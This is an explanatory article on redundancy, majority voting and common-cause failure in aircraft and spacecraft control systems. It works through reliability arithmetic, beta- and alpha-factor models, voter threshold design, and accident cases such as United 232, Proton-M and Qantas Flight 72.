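# Redundancy, voting and common-mode failure in automated control systems

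## Channels, voters and the assumption of independent failure

Redundancy in a control system means having more units than the job needs, so that the system keeps working, or at least stops safely, when one of them breaks. Aircraft flight controls, spacecraft computers and nuclear reactor protection systems depend on it. Usually, several units do the same job in parallel, and a device compares their results and passes on a single value. This protects the system only to the extent that the units fail at different times and for different reasons.

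An autopilot that holds an aircraft's nose at a fixed angle shows why one unit is not enough. A sensor measures the angle, a computer compares it with the angle the pilot selected, and an actuator moves the elevator (the hinged surface on the tail) to remove the difference. Then the sensor measures again. If the sensor sticks at two degrees nose-up while the aircraft is flying level, the computer commands the elevator to lower the nose. The reading does not change, so the computer keeps commanding nose-down. The aircraft dives even though every part except the sensor is working to specification. Nothing in the loop can reveal the fault, because there is no second reading to compare with the first.

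### One, two and three channels

Engineers call a complete unit of this kind a channel, whether it is a sensor, a computer or a chain of both. Adding a second sensor to the autopilot gives it two channels, one reading zero degrees and the other reading two. Comparing them reveals that there is a fault, but not which sensor is faulty. The old maritime adage "never go to sea with two chronometers; take one or three" reflects the same problem with clocks.

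A two-channel system can still respond usefully to a disagreement by stopping. For example, an autopilot disconnects, a warning sounds, and the pilot takes over. A system that switches itself off safely after a fault is called fail-passive, though some computer scientists use the word more narrowly, for a system whose output freezes at a constant value. Fail-passive behaviour is good enough where a person or a backup can take over, or where stopping is itself safe. A computer that the aircraft cannot fly without has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a fault.

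With three channels, if two sensors read zero degrees and one reads two, a voter, the hardware or software that turns several outputs into one value, can pass on zero and the autopilot carries on. Voters work by majority rule, but real sensors never agree exactly, so practical voters also need rules for how much difference counts as disagreement. The voter treats agreement as evidence of correctness because it has no independent access to the true angle.

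After its first fault, a three-channel system becomes a two-channel system, and a further disagreement will stop it, so someone needs to know about the first fault. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, warn that masking a fault can conceal a gradual and eventually fatal loss of redundancy. Practical designs therefore report the outvoted channel as well as overriding it.

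### Faults, failures and shared causes

A fault is a defect or wrong state in a part, such as a cracked solder joint or a mistaken line of code. A failure is the loss of the service that the part should provide. A fault can exist for years before it causes a failure. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until some input activates it. For example, a program may contain a mistake in a branch that runs only at a rare combination of speed and altitude, and work correctly until the aircraft meets that combination.

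Dormant faults can defeat redundancy. Three computers running the same program contain the same mistake, and because they also receive the same inputs, the rare combination of inputs that activates it does so in all three at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which two or more channels fail from one shared cause. Other possible causes include the failure of a shared power supply, a flood in the equipment room, or a technician miscalibrating every sensor in the same way.

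A common-mode failure is a common-cause failure in which the channels fail in the same way, so they may agree on a wrong output. A voter can easily detect that a flood has disabled two of three computers, because it receives one value instead of three. But if two of three sensors freeze at the same wrong angle, the voter accepts the majority value and discards the only correct reading.

The main defence against shared design mistakes is diversity, which means using different hardware, software, sensing principles or development teams for each channel so that the channels are less likely to contain the same faults. Avižienis and colleagues explain that identical channels can be adequate against physical wear and breakage, but only on the assumption that hardware components fail independently. They hold that channels need separate designs to protect against a design fault that the same input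 reliably activates.

### The arithmetic of two out of three

Let *p* be the probability that one channel fails during some period, say one flight, and suppose for the moment that the voter is perfect. The system fails when at least two of its three channels fail. There are three ways to pick the two that fail while the other survives, each with probability *p* × *p* × (1 − *p*). There is one way for all three to fail, with probability *p* × *p* × *p*. Adding these gives

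3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

For *p* = 0.001 this comes to 0.000003 − 0.000000002, or about 3 in a million. A single channel would fail 1,000 times in a million, so the three channels with their voter are some 333 times better. The gain depends heavily on how good the channels were to begin with:

| Failure probability of one channel | Failure probability of two-out-of-three | Improvement |
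|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.648 | worse than one channel |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.028 | about 3.6 times |
| 0.01 | 0.000298 | about 34 times |
| 0.001 | 0.000002998 | about 333 times |

Voting gives no benefit at *p* = 0.5 and makes the system less reliable above that, because a majority of the channels is then more likely to fail than any given channel.

A channel's failure probability, *p*, rises with time. If channels fail at a constant rate and have an average life of *T* hours, *p* passes 0.5 at about 0.69*T*. On any mission longer than that, the voted trio is less likely to survive than a single channel. The trio's average life is also shorter, at five-sixths of *T*, because once one channel has failed the system needs both of the others. Triplication can therefore give a very high probability of completing a short mission, but it does not make equipment last longer.

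### From von Neumann to the Saturn rocket

The expression 3*p*² − 2*p*³ appears in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures that the mathematician John von Neumann gave at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952 and that were published in 1956. Von Neumann (1952) asked how a machine could give dependable results when every relay, vacuum tube or neuron in it occasionally misfires. His basic idea was to feed the same data into several identical machines and accept the result that most of them produced.

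He did not treat the voter as perfect. His "majority organ" malfunctions with probability ε, and each of its three input lines is wrong with probability at most η. If the errors on the lines are independent, and the lines should all be carrying the same signal, then the output is wrong with probability at most

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³),

which is less than ε + 3η². Without those two conditions he could guarantee only ε + 3η. The missing square decides whether the method works. For small errors ε + 3η² can be smaller than η, so that a vote cleans up the signal. But ε + 3η is always larger than η, and over a long chain of operations the guarantee soon becomes worthless.

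A machine also cannot be more reliable than the single part that delivers its output. To get round this limit, von Neumann proposed carrying every signal on a bundle of many lines. The signal would count as a "yes" if at least 93 per cent of the lines were active and as a "no" if at most 7 per cent were. He calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 lines to keep errors to one every eight hours, and he judged the scheme impractical with the components of his day.

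In that scheme, he split the result of each vote in the bundle into three lines. Three copies of one signal are always right or wrong together, so a further vote among them would achieve nothing. He therefore placed a shuffling stage between votes so that the lines meeting at the next voter came from different places, but he offered only a conjecture about which shuffle would make them independent. He assumed that the parts themselves malfunctioned independently, although he wrote that it would be "a good deal more realistic" to let malfunctions depend on one another and on the state of the network.

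Engineers in Czechoslovakia built a voting computer, SAPO, in the 1950s. Lyons and Vanderkulk, at IBM, worked out the version that became standard in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (1962). Triple modular redundancy uses three copies of a module and a majority vote, which masks one faulty copy. They had in mind space and military computers that nobody could repair during a mission. These typically needed a 95 per cent chance of running for a hundred hours, but the computers then available failed after roughly a hundred hours on average. Without redundancy, every component would have had to last about twenty times longer to meet that requirement.

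Tripling the whole computer would not have met the requirement. Over a period equal to its average life, a single machine with a constant failure rate survives with probability 0.37, and the formula gives 0.31 for three such machines with a vote on their final outputs. Lyons and Vanderkulk instead divided the computer into small modules, each very unlikely to fail during the mission, and tripled and voted on every one. With perfect voters, 60 modules were enough to reach a survival probability of 0.95. They concluded that redundancy supplements reliable components and simple design but cannot replace them.

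IBM built the guidance computer for NASA's Saturn rockets in the 1960s, with triple modular redundancy in its logic. A NASA guide to spaceborne computers, in the archive of the NASA Office of Logic Design, describes majority voting as a popular scheme and also covers alternatives such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's experimental STAR computer, which kept unpowered spares and switched one in when it found a permanent fault. Spares save power, but the machine must first detect the fault and identify the broken part, whereas voting masks the fault without any diagnosis.

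### The voter as a single point of failure

A system with a single voter fails at least as often as the voter does. If the three channels from the earlier example, each with *p* = 0.001, feed a voter that fails once in 100,000 flights, the system fails about 13 times in a million flights instead of 3, and the voter causes ten of those failures. If the voter were as unreliable as a single channel, the redundancy would gain nothing. A single voter makes sense only because it can be much simpler than the channels it compares, and therefore much less likely to fail.

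The alternative is to triplicate the voter as well. In the IBM scheme, each trio of modules feeds three voters, and each voter feeds one copy of the next module. A failed voter then corrupts the input of only one copy, and the next vote removes the error. The Saturn computer used triplicated voters for this reason. The protection ends where the three signals have to become one movement of one control surface, and von Neumann's limit applies again.

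Voters also require extra hardware. Lyons and Vanderkulk assumed a reliability of 0.999 for each module's voting circuits and found that their example computer then had to be divided into 67 modules to reach a reliability of 0.95, which made it 3.2 times its original size. Dividing it further raised reliability to a peak of 0.988 at about 1,000 modules, when the computer was six times its original size. Beyond that, the added voters caused more failures than they prevented.

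### The multiplication

Every favourable number so far depends on treating the probability that two channels both fail as *p* × *p*. In general, the probability that channels A and B both fail equals the probability that A fails multiplied by the probability that B fails *given that A has failed*. Using *p* for the second quantity assumes that A's failure is no evidence about B, but it is evidence if they share a power supply, a program or an exposed position on the fuselage. If B fails one time in ten when A has failed, instead of one time in a thousand, both fail in one flight out of 10,000 instead of one in a million. Tests of either channel by itself would show nothing unusual.

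Unless the channels fail independently, each channel's reliability is a poor guide to the system's reliability. Suppose each of three channels fails with probability 0.001, with no assumption about how often their failures coincide. If no two channels fail together, the voted system never fails. If all three always fail together, it fails with probability 0.001, the same as a single channel. In the worst case, the channels always fail in pairs, with the three possible pairs equally likely, and the system fails with probability 0.0015, which is 1.5 times the probability for a single channel. The familiar figure of 3 in a million is near the bottom of this range and is correct only if the failures are independent.

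Early designers openly relied on independent failure, and Lyons and Vanderkulk listed it among their numbered assumptions. They ran a simulation on an IBM 704 that "broke" randomly chosen components one after another until the redundant machine stopped working. The simulation tested how the modules and voters were connected, but it could not test independence because it chose each component without regard to earlier failures. Avižienis and colleagues later used the term lack of "failure independence coverage" for cases where common-mode failures occur in a system whose designers had assumed independent ones. Reliability engineers quantify part of this dependence with the beta factor, the fraction of a channel's failures that come from causes it shares with the others.

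The formula leaves out the number that matters most for any real system, which is the probability that a second channel will fail once the first has failed. When this probability is far larger than *p*, the second channel adds much less protection than the formula predicts.

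## How one cause disables several channels

In *Common Cause Failures*, the reliability engineer Rausand separates root causes, which explain why the first channel failed, from coupling factors, which explain why the others failed with it. A root cause might be a crack, a short circuit or a technician's mistake. A coupling factor, such as a shared room or a shared drawing, lets that event reach the other channels. Engineers cannot foresee every root cause, so many defences against common-cause failure remove coupling factors.

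| What the channels share | How one event reaches them all | Usual defence |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Fire, a burst pipe or flying debris hits them together | Distance, barriers, separate routes |
| Power or wiring | One supply, connector or command line fails | Separate supplies, no line common to all channels |
| Environment | Heat, moisture or vibration exceeds what any of them can stand, or ice blocks several airspeed probes | Protection, testing, different sensing principles |
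| Installation and maintenance | One person repeats one mistake | Different staff for each channel, parts that fit only one way |
| Design | One input activates the same fault in each | Diverse hardware and software |
| Specification | Every team builds the same wrong requirement | Independent review of the requirements |

### United 232: three hydraulic systems in one tail

The McDonnell Douglas DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems, each powered by a different engine. It could fly and land on any one of them, but it could not fly normally if all three failed, because the pilots could not move the control surfaces by hand.

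The DC-10's designers had considered engine debris. They ran hydraulic systems 1 and 3 along opposite sides of the fuselage and kept system 2 behind the rear spar of the wing, away from fragments of the wing engines. Because the third engine was in the tail, they ran system 3's lines there no further back than the inner elevator actuators. But all three systems had to power the elevators, so all three had lines near that engine.

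On 19 July 1989, the front fan disk of the tail engine broke apart while United Airlines Flight 232 was cruising at 37,000 feet. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines Flight 232* (1990), fragments cut the lines of hydraulic systems 1 and 3 in the right horizontal stabiliser. On the severed ends, investigators found titanium, which was present in the engine's fan but not in the surrounding airframe. System 2's pumps were on the engine, and the disintegrating fan tore away some of the system's hoses and other parts. Within about a minute, the control surfaces had stopped responding. The crew steered with the thrust of the two remaining engines as far as Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft broke up on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 111 died in the accident and another died 31 days later.

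The root cause was a flaw in one piece of metal, from which a crack had grown over 17 years of service. The flaw led to a common-cause failure because of its location. In 1970 the manufacturer had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, that the probability of one engine's failure harming other engines or systems was "extremely remote". The manufacturer, the FAA and the airline all thought complete hydraulic loss too unlikely to need an emergency procedure. In *Fear of Flying*, in the Los Angeles Times, the head of a private safety institute said that design engineers expected such a loss about once every 300 years.

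Engines threw out debris much more often than that. The NTSB's review covered 203 such events on transport aircraft between 1976 and 1983, and about one in eight caused significant or severe damage to the aircraft. Any estimate that multiplied the failure rates of three hydraulic systems would have missed this hazard.

After the crash, the FAA required a valve that closes when the fluid in system 3 runs low. The valve sits ahead of the horizontal stabiliser, so damage in the tail no longer drains the lines that serve the wings.

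### The space station: one command line to three computers

On 13 June 2007, all of the triplicated computers that control the Russian part of the International Space Station lost power. IEEE Spectrum's *Space Station* (2007), which draws on internal NASA reports, describes how the station's atmosphere control system stopped and the autopilot could no longer fire thrusters to hold the station steady while a visiting space shuttle undocked. Spaceflight's *Legacy of ISS Computer Crisis* (2008) quotes a NASA official who said that Russian and American engineers first suspected a large truss that the crew had attached about a minute before the failure.

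The cause turned out to be a device meant to protect the computers from power surges. When it detected a dangerous surge, it switched them off through a single "power off" command path that led to all three processing units. A malfunctioning dehumidifier nearby had been giving off bursts of moist air. Water condensed on the device's connector, the pins corroded, and one line short-circuited, which had the same effect as a genuine command to switch off.

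The three units could fail this way without being defective, and a fourth on the same line would have failed too. The crew got the computers working by bypassing the device with jumper cables, before anyone understood why that helped. The bypass removed the coupling factor but left the computers exposed to real surges.

### Proton-M: three sensors upside down

The Russian Proton-M rocket that crashed on 2 July 2013 had three sensor units measuring how fast its nose was swinging sideways (yaw). A three-channel control system compared their readings to reject a faulty one. Zak (2013) reports in *Russia's Proton crashes with a trio of navigation satellites* that all three yaw units were 180 degrees out of position, although the three pitch units were correct. An inverted yaw unit measures a swing to the left as a swing to the right, so the control system steered the engines in the direction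 that made each swing worse. Because the three readings agreed, the comparison gave no reason to reject any of them. The rocket hit the ground about 33 seconds after liftoff.

This was a common-mode failure. It began on 16 November 2011, when a technician installed sensors the wrong way round. Locating pins should have prevented the mistake, but enough force could fasten a sensor without the pins entering their holes. The cables still reached the correct sockets, and electrical tests found no problem because the circuits worked. The technician, a supervisor and a quality inspector all signed the assembly log. The investigating commission's statement, published by Russian Space News (2013), describes marks of force on three of the six sensors, similar to marks investigators made by deliberately fitting sensors the wrong way round.

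Military inspectors had once attended this installation. According to *Investigation in accident of carrier rocket proton-M with Glonass satellites*, the Investigative Committee of the Russian Federation charged the head of their office with negligence for taking the installation off their task list. He had done so partly because of staff cuts and partly because it had caused no trouble for a long time. The triplicated sensors could not replace the inspection, since one worker could make the same mistake on all of them.

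### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model accounts for shared causes with one extra parameter, β, which is the fraction of a channel's failure probability *p* that comes from shared causes. The remaining fraction, 1 − β, comes from causes specific to that channel. The model assumes that every channel in the group fails whenever the shared cause occurs, as the software company PTC explains in *Beta Factor Model*.

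A two-out-of-three system then fails either because the shared cause occurs or because at least two channels happen to fail separately. Leaving out some very small terms, the probability is

β*p* + 3[(1 − β)*p*]².

If *p* is 0.001, as before, and β is 5 per cent, the shared part of the failure probability is 0.00005 and the independent part is 0.0000027. Together they give about 5 failures in 100,000 flights, compared with 100 for a single channel. Triplication therefore reduces failures by a factor of about 19, compared with 333 when the channels fail independently.

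| β | Failure probability of two-out-of-three | Improvement over one channel | Upper limit, 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000003 | 333 times | none |
| 1% | 0.000013 | 77 times | 100 times |
| 5% | 0.000053 | 19 times | 20 times |
| 10% | 0.000102 | 9.8 times | 10 times |
| 100% | 0.001 | none | none |

The limit in the last column comes from the first term of the formula. The system fails with probability at least β*p*, however rarely the channels fail separately, so *p* divided by the system's failure probability is at most 1/β.

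A fourth channel does not raise this limit. If a four-channel system needs only two working channels and failures are independent, the fourth channel reduces system failures from 3 in a million flights to 4 in a billion. With β at 5 per cent, it reduces them only from 5.3 to 5.0 in 100,000. Keeping three channels and halving β would reduce them to 2.8 in 100,000. Money is therefore usually better spent on separating the existing channels than on adding another.

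### Where the value of β comes from

Engineers cannot measure β by observing one new system, because with the figures above the shared cause would occur only once in 20,000 flights. They instead estimate β either by scoring the design or by pooling data from many similar systems.

The best-known scoring method is in part 6 of IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat credit the standard with making the beta-factor model the de facto choice. An annex to part 6 lists 37 questions on matters such as cable separation, channel diversity and the training of maintenance staff. Each measure earns points, and a table converts the total into β, which ranges from 0.5 to 5 per cent for logic units and from 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and actuators, which are more exposed to heat, dirt and vibration.

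The points come from engineering judgement, as they do in comparable methods. *Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model* gives programmable channels up to 85 points in one column for separate circuit boards, 90 for separate racks and 95 for separate rooms. The order is sensible, but it is hard to see what observation could show that a separate room should get 95 points rather than 120. A β from such a table is better for comparing two designs than for predicting how often either will fail.

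The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission maintains a database of common-cause events at power plants, which records how many similar components failed together and what linked them. Analysts use it to estimate what fraction of pump, valve or generator failures are shared. For identical hardware, the fraction is typically between 1 and 10 per cent. These estimates rest on real events, but the events are rare, and the pooled data come from plants with different layouts and maintenance practices. Analysts also have to decide how to count a component that was damaged but still running.

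### Partial failures and the alpha-factor model

A shared cause can disable some channels and leave others working. The NTSB's review of earlier accidents includes a Boeing 747 that struck approach lights in 1971 and a Lockheed L-1011 whose tail engine threw out its fan in 1981. Each lost three of its four hydraulic systems and landed safely on the fourth. In 1985, another 747 lost all four over Japan after a faulty repair to its pressure bulkhead gave way, and more than 500 people died. A fourth channel can therefore save an aircraft when the loss is partial, a case the beta-factor model excludes. Even so, the NTSB saw no inherent safety advantage in adding hydraulic systems beyond the number on existing airliners. It recommended research into backups with a different source of power, which would remove a coupling factor.

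The alpha-factor model can represent events that disable some channels in a group but not all of them. α₁ is the fraction of failure events that affect exactly one channel, α₂ is the fraction that affect exactly two, and so on. Analysts can estimate these fractions by counting events in a database.

Suppose records of three-channel systems contain 100 failure events, of which 95 affected one channel, four affected two and one affected all three. Of the resulting 106 channel failures, 11 were shared, so β would be about 10 per cent. With *p* = 0.001, the beta-factor model gives about 10 shared failures in 100,000 flights, each disabling all three channels. The alpha-factor model gives about 14 events that disable at least two channels, including about 3 that disable all three. The beta-factor model therefore underestimates how often the vote fails and overestimates how often every channel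 is lost. The difference matters if a pilot or backup could use one surviving channel.

### Why β is close to 1 for shared software

Identical pumps can have a small β because they wear out at different times, but identical programs given the same inputs normally fail together. For these software failures, β is close to 1 and voting gives almost no protection. In 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket lost both its primary and backup inertial reference units to the same software error.

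The value can fall below 1 if the channels differ in a way that affects the fault. Their sensors may give slightly different readings, or their computers may run slightly out of step, so that a timing-dependent fault appears in only one channel. Designers cannot count on this, because a fault that depends only on the aircraft's speed and altitude will still appear in all of them.

Even a small proportion of software failures substantially reduces the benefit of triplication. Suppose one in twenty of a channel's failures comes from its software, with β equal to 1, and the rest have a β of 5 per cent. The overall β is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or nearly 10 per cent, and the benefit falls from a factor of 19 to 10.

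Having separate teams write the programs should lower β, though by less than if the programs failed independently, because different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. It does not protect against a mistaken requirement. If the specification contains the wrong speed limit, every team that follows it correctly will build in the wrong limit.

### How aircraft designers look for shared causes

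A manufacturer has to find coupling factors before a new aircraft enters service, when the aircraft has no accident record. ARP4761A, a safety-assessment guideline from the standards body SAE International, describes three complementary ways to search for them.

In a zonal analysis, engineers divide the aircraft into physical zones and examine everything installed in each one, first on drawings and later on the aircraft itself. They look for ways one item could damage its neighbours, such as a pipe that could leak onto a connector or a bracket a mechanic might use as a step. A comparable review of the space station could have identified the dehumidifier beside the computers' power equipment as a hazard.

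A particular-risks analysis starts with a hazard that can affect several zones or systems, such as a burst engine, a burst tyre, a bird strike or lightning. For an engine burst, engineers draw the paths that fragments could take and check which systems lie along them. They then move or shield the vulnerable parts.

The result of a debris analysis depends on the fragments it assumes. The FAA published its advice on where debris might go in March 1988, almost 18 years after it accepted the DC-10's protection against engine failure. The advice assumed that a disk would break into three pieces and that only one would penetrate the aircraft. It did not specifically address large segments of a fan disk like those from Flight 232. The NTSB found that the actual damage did not match the predicted pattern and asked the FAA to revise the advice.

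Safety engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident. Where an accident requires two failures together, the tree has an AND gate, and the calculation multiplies their probabilities, which assumes that the failures are independent. In a common-mode analysis, the analyst tests this assumption at each important gate by checking whether the failures could both arise from a shared design, specification, supplier, installation procedure or maintenance crew. Three Proton yaw sensors fitted by one technician with one set of instructions would fail that check. The manufacturer then has to remove the connection, or show that the shared failure is acceptably unlikely and add it to the tree as a separate event.

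## How voters and monitors choose between disagreeing channels

Two healthy channels can fail to protect a system from a faulty third if the rules for choosing among the three are poor. The rules must determine which value the system uses at each moment and when it should stop using a channel altogether.

### Exact voting

An exact voter compares the channels' outputs bit for bit and passes on the majority value. Butler (2008) explains in *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance* that this method assumes healthy channels hold identical data, including internal data. Any bit that differs may then indicate a fault, and the designer does not have to decide how large a difference to tolerate.

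Redundant computers produce identical outputs only if they process identical inputs in step. If an aircraft is gaining one knot per second, one computer may read its airspeed as 250.00 knots and another, a twentieth of a second later, as 250.05. Their elevator commands will then differ slightly, and an exact voter will register a disagreement even though both computers are healthy. Designers therefore synchronise the computers' clocks and have the computers exchange sensor readings before calculating anything. It is difficult to design an exchange that gives every computer the same numbers even when one of the participating units is faulty.

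Exact voting also conflicts with diversity, because two correct programs written by different teams may add the same numbers in a different order, round them differently and disagree in the last digit.

### Inexact voting: the median and the mean

Synchronisation cannot make three sensors agree exactly, because each has its own noise and calibration error. Inexact voting tolerates small differences and derives one value from the three readings. The usual method is mid-value selection, which passes on the median. The main alternative is to average the readings.

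Suppose an aircraft is flying at a steady 251 knots. Sensor A reads 250 and sensor B reads 252. Sensor C starts at 251 but drifts upwards by one knot per second.

| Time | A | B | C | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 250 | 252 | 251 | 251 | 251 |
| 10 s | 250 | 252 | 261 | 252 | 254.3 |
| 30 s | 250 | 252 | 281 | 252 | 261 |
| 60 s | 250 | 252 | 311 | 252 | 271 |

The median never moves more than one knot from the true speed, while the mean includes a third of C's error, however large that error becomes. After a minute, an autopilot using the mean would be slowing an aircraft already flying at the right speed.

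Butler explains why the median works. If the faulty reading is the highest or lowest of the three, the median comes from a healthy sensor. If it is in the middle, it lies between two healthy readings, so it is acceptable. The argument fails if two sensors freeze at the same wrong value.

When all three sensors are healthy, averaging is more precise than taking the median. With ordinary random noise, the mean has about 58 per cent of the scatter of a single sensor, and the median about 67 per cent. This small gain rarely justifies averaging, because one faulty sensor can shift the mean without limit.

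Some systems combine the channels at the actuators instead, which avoids relying on a single electronic voter. Butler calls this mechanical voting. Each channel supplies part of the force that moves a control surface, and the healthy channels overpower the faulty one. The surface does not move exactly as commanded, but the control loop measures and corrects the remaining error.

### When to reject a channel

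The median masks sensor C's drift, but C no longer adds any protection. Redundancy management is the logic that detects such a channel, removes it and decides how to continue with the rest. It needs a threshold for how far a channel may differ from the others, and a persistence time for how long the difference must last before the logic rejects the channel.

With a threshold of eight knots from the median and a persistence time of one second, the logic would reject C after about ten seconds. The output of a system using the mean would then drop from 254.3 knots to 251 in a single step. Raising the threshold to 28 knots would delay rejection to about 30 seconds and increase the step to ten knots, enough to make an autopilot react sharply. The output of a median voter that switched to averaging A and B would change by only one knot in either case.

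*An Analysis of Redundancy Management Algorithms for Asynchronous Fault Tolerant Control Systems* (Davis, 1987) describes a complete set of rules for choosing between disagreeing channels. NASA engineers designed them for an experimental helicopter control system with four computers running on independent clocks. The voter received a new set of values every 50 milliseconds, an interval called a frame. Its mid-value version averaged each channel's differences from the others and compared the result with a tolerance of 4 per cent of the signal's amplitude. The voter rejected a channel only after it had stayed outside the tolerance for 20 frames, or one second, a threshold the designer had arrived at by testing.

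The voter also rejected a channel whose clock was more than 0.2 seconds ahead or behind, or had stopped. This check was necessary because an old value can look reasonable. A frozen sensor reading, for example, may remain close to the true value until the aircraft manoeuvres.

Other voters in Davis's study reduced the effect of unsynchronised clocks by extrapolating each signal to a common time. The simplest version multiplied the rate of change by the time difference and added the result to the signal's last value. This allows a tighter comparison between changing signals but amplifies noise. If each of two readings taken 50 milliseconds apart may be wrong by 0.1 units, the calculated rate of change may be wrong by 4 units per second.

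Designers also have to decide whether a rejected channel can return. Davis's mid-value voter readmitted a channel after it had agreed with the others for 40 consecutive frames, or two seconds. Readmission restores redundancy after a passing disturbance, but it allows an intermittent fault to return repeatedly. Permanent rejection prevents this, but the system may lose a usable channel.

The voting method has to change as channels drop out. With all four channels working, Davis's mid-value voter discarded the oldest reading and took the middle of the other three. With three channels it took the median, and with two it used the more recent reading. The voter could not identify a third failure, because two disagreeing channels leave no majority. Designers can then either make the system fail-passive or use a self-test to choose between the two channels. A single remaining channel has to detect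 its own faults.

When the automatic logic cannot choose, the pilots must decide, and they may also choose wrongly. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau describes an Airbus crew whose airspeed readings temporarily disagreed. Engine alerts had pushed the relevant message off the screen, and by the time the crew acted on it, the airspeeds matched again. The crew concluded that the problem was in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The procedure listed false stall warnings as a possible effect of this fault, so they disregarded a real stall warning during the approach.

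### Tight and loose thresholds

A tight threshold detects faults early but also rejects healthy channels. Engineers on the Space Shuttle found the choice very difficult, according to an account in the archive of the NASA Office of Logic Design. They allowed a single parameter to vary by three standard deviations of its normal scatter. They allowed the difference between two parameters to vary by √2 times as much, because the difference between two independent noisy signals has √2 times the scatter of either. They usually had to calculate the scatter from theory because they lacked suitable test data. Where the system could not tolerate an error of that size, they tightened the limit and accepted a greater risk of false alarms.

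A monitor without a persistence time produces frequent false alarms even with a limit of three standard deviations. If the noise follows a bell curve, the difference between two healthy sensors will exceed the limit in about one comparison out of 370. At 25 comparisons per second, that is a false alarm every 15 seconds. Requiring two consecutive violations reduces the rate to one every hour and a half, and requiring three reduces it to one in about 560 hours.

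These figures assume that successive readings are independent, but often they are not. If the aircraft flies slightly sideways, sensors on opposite sides of the fuselage may disagree for several seconds even though they all work properly. Twenty-five violations in a row are then much weaker evidence of a fault than the multiplication implies.

A loose threshold can let a smaller fault continue indefinitely. A seven-knot error in one sensor would never exceed an eight-knot limit, but it would shift the average of two sensors by 3.5 knots. A median would limit the immediate effect, but the system would still count the faulty channel as healthy when the next failure occurred.

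A long persistence time has a similar drawback, because the system may use bad data while it waits. Designers can hold the last good value during this interval, but they then need a safe way to return to live data.

### Command/monitor pairs

A command/monitor pair uses two computing lanes in one unit to detect faults without a majority vote. The command lane calculates an order and sends it to the actuator, while the monitor lane repeats the calculation and compares the results. If the two results differ by too much for too long, the unit shuts itself down or gives up the affected function, and another unit takes over.

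When its two lanes disagree, a command/monitor pair stops using both, so it does not need to establish which is wrong. Three voted channels can continue through one fault without interruption. Surviving the same fault with command/monitor pairs takes two pairs, or four lanes, and there is a short delay while control transfers from one pair to the other. The paired design does not need a voter to combine the units' commands, but the logic that transfers control has to work.

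The Airbus A330 uses such pairs in its flight control computers. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), each lane has its own processor, memory and power supply, and separate teams wrote the two lanes' software from the same specification. The lanes' clocks are not synchronised, so the lanes read the sensors at slightly different times.

These small timing differences mean that a command/monitor pair also needs a threshold and a persistence time. If the limits are too tight, healthy computers may shut down, as all three primary computers of an A330 did when it landed at Taipei in 2020. The comparison also cannot detect a mistake in the specification that both lanes follow.

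### Qantas Flight 72

Redundancy management logic can itself contain design faults. Butler notes that such faults caused most of the problems found in flight tests of the AFTI F-16, an experimental fighter. On Qantas Flight 72, a fault in this logic allowed the failure of one unit to cause a sudden dive.

The flight left Singapore for Perth on 7 October 2008 with 303 passengers and 12 crew. The A330 had three air data inertial reference units, which supplied airspeed, altitude, angle of attack and other measurements. While the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet, unit 1 began sending brief, incorrect values (spikes) without marking the air data as invalid. The other two units worked normally throughout the flight.

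The autopilot disconnected within seconds, and the crew received warnings that the aircraft was flying both too slowly and too fast. Switching off the air data part of unit 1 would have prevented what followed, but they received no message to do so. Two minutes after the spikes began, the flight control computers commanded the nose down. The captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick, but for about two seconds this had no effect. The aircraft reached 8.4 degrees nose-down and descended 690 feet before he returned it to its assigned altitude.

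The first pitch-down threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously, and another 39 people received hospital treatment. More than 60 passengers had been seated with their belts unfastened. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes after the first. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed about 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

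The computers had commanded the nose down because they had calculated a dangerously high angle of attack. For most measurements they used the median of the three units, which would have excluded the spikes. Airbus had avoided the median for angle of attack because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the fuselage, with sensor 1 on the left. In sideways flight, sensors 2 and 3 could both give similar wrong values, which would make the median wrong too. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and checked for faults using all three.

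The checks ran 25 times per second. If any sensor differed too much from the median for more than one second, the computer rejected that sensor's air data unit for the rest of the flight. As soon as sensor 1 or 2 exceeded a limit, the computer also held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. It then accepted one new average of the two sensors without comparing them with the median or applying its usual limit on how fast the value could change.

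These rules handled most faults correctly. A lasting error led to rejection after one second, before the held value expired. A single short spike had ended by the time the computer returned to live data. The gap appeared when one spike ended in less than a second and another was present 1.2 seconds after the first had begun. Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in simulation with these values:

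| Time | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Value used by the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| First spike begins | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3°, held from before the spike |
| First spike ends, within 1 second | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3°, still held |
| 1.2 seconds after the first spike began | 50.6° | 2.3° | about 26°, accepted without a check |

Sensors 2 and 3 were both correct when the computer accepted 26 degrees, but the logic did not use the median. The computer responded with ten degrees of nose-down elevator, four from its stall protection and six from a correction for the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed. The limit on how fast the value could change then prolonged the error. Airbus's simulation matched the flight data when a second spike lasted 0.4 seconds past the end of the hold. But the calculated angle fell so gradually that the pitch-down command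 lasted about 1.8 seconds.

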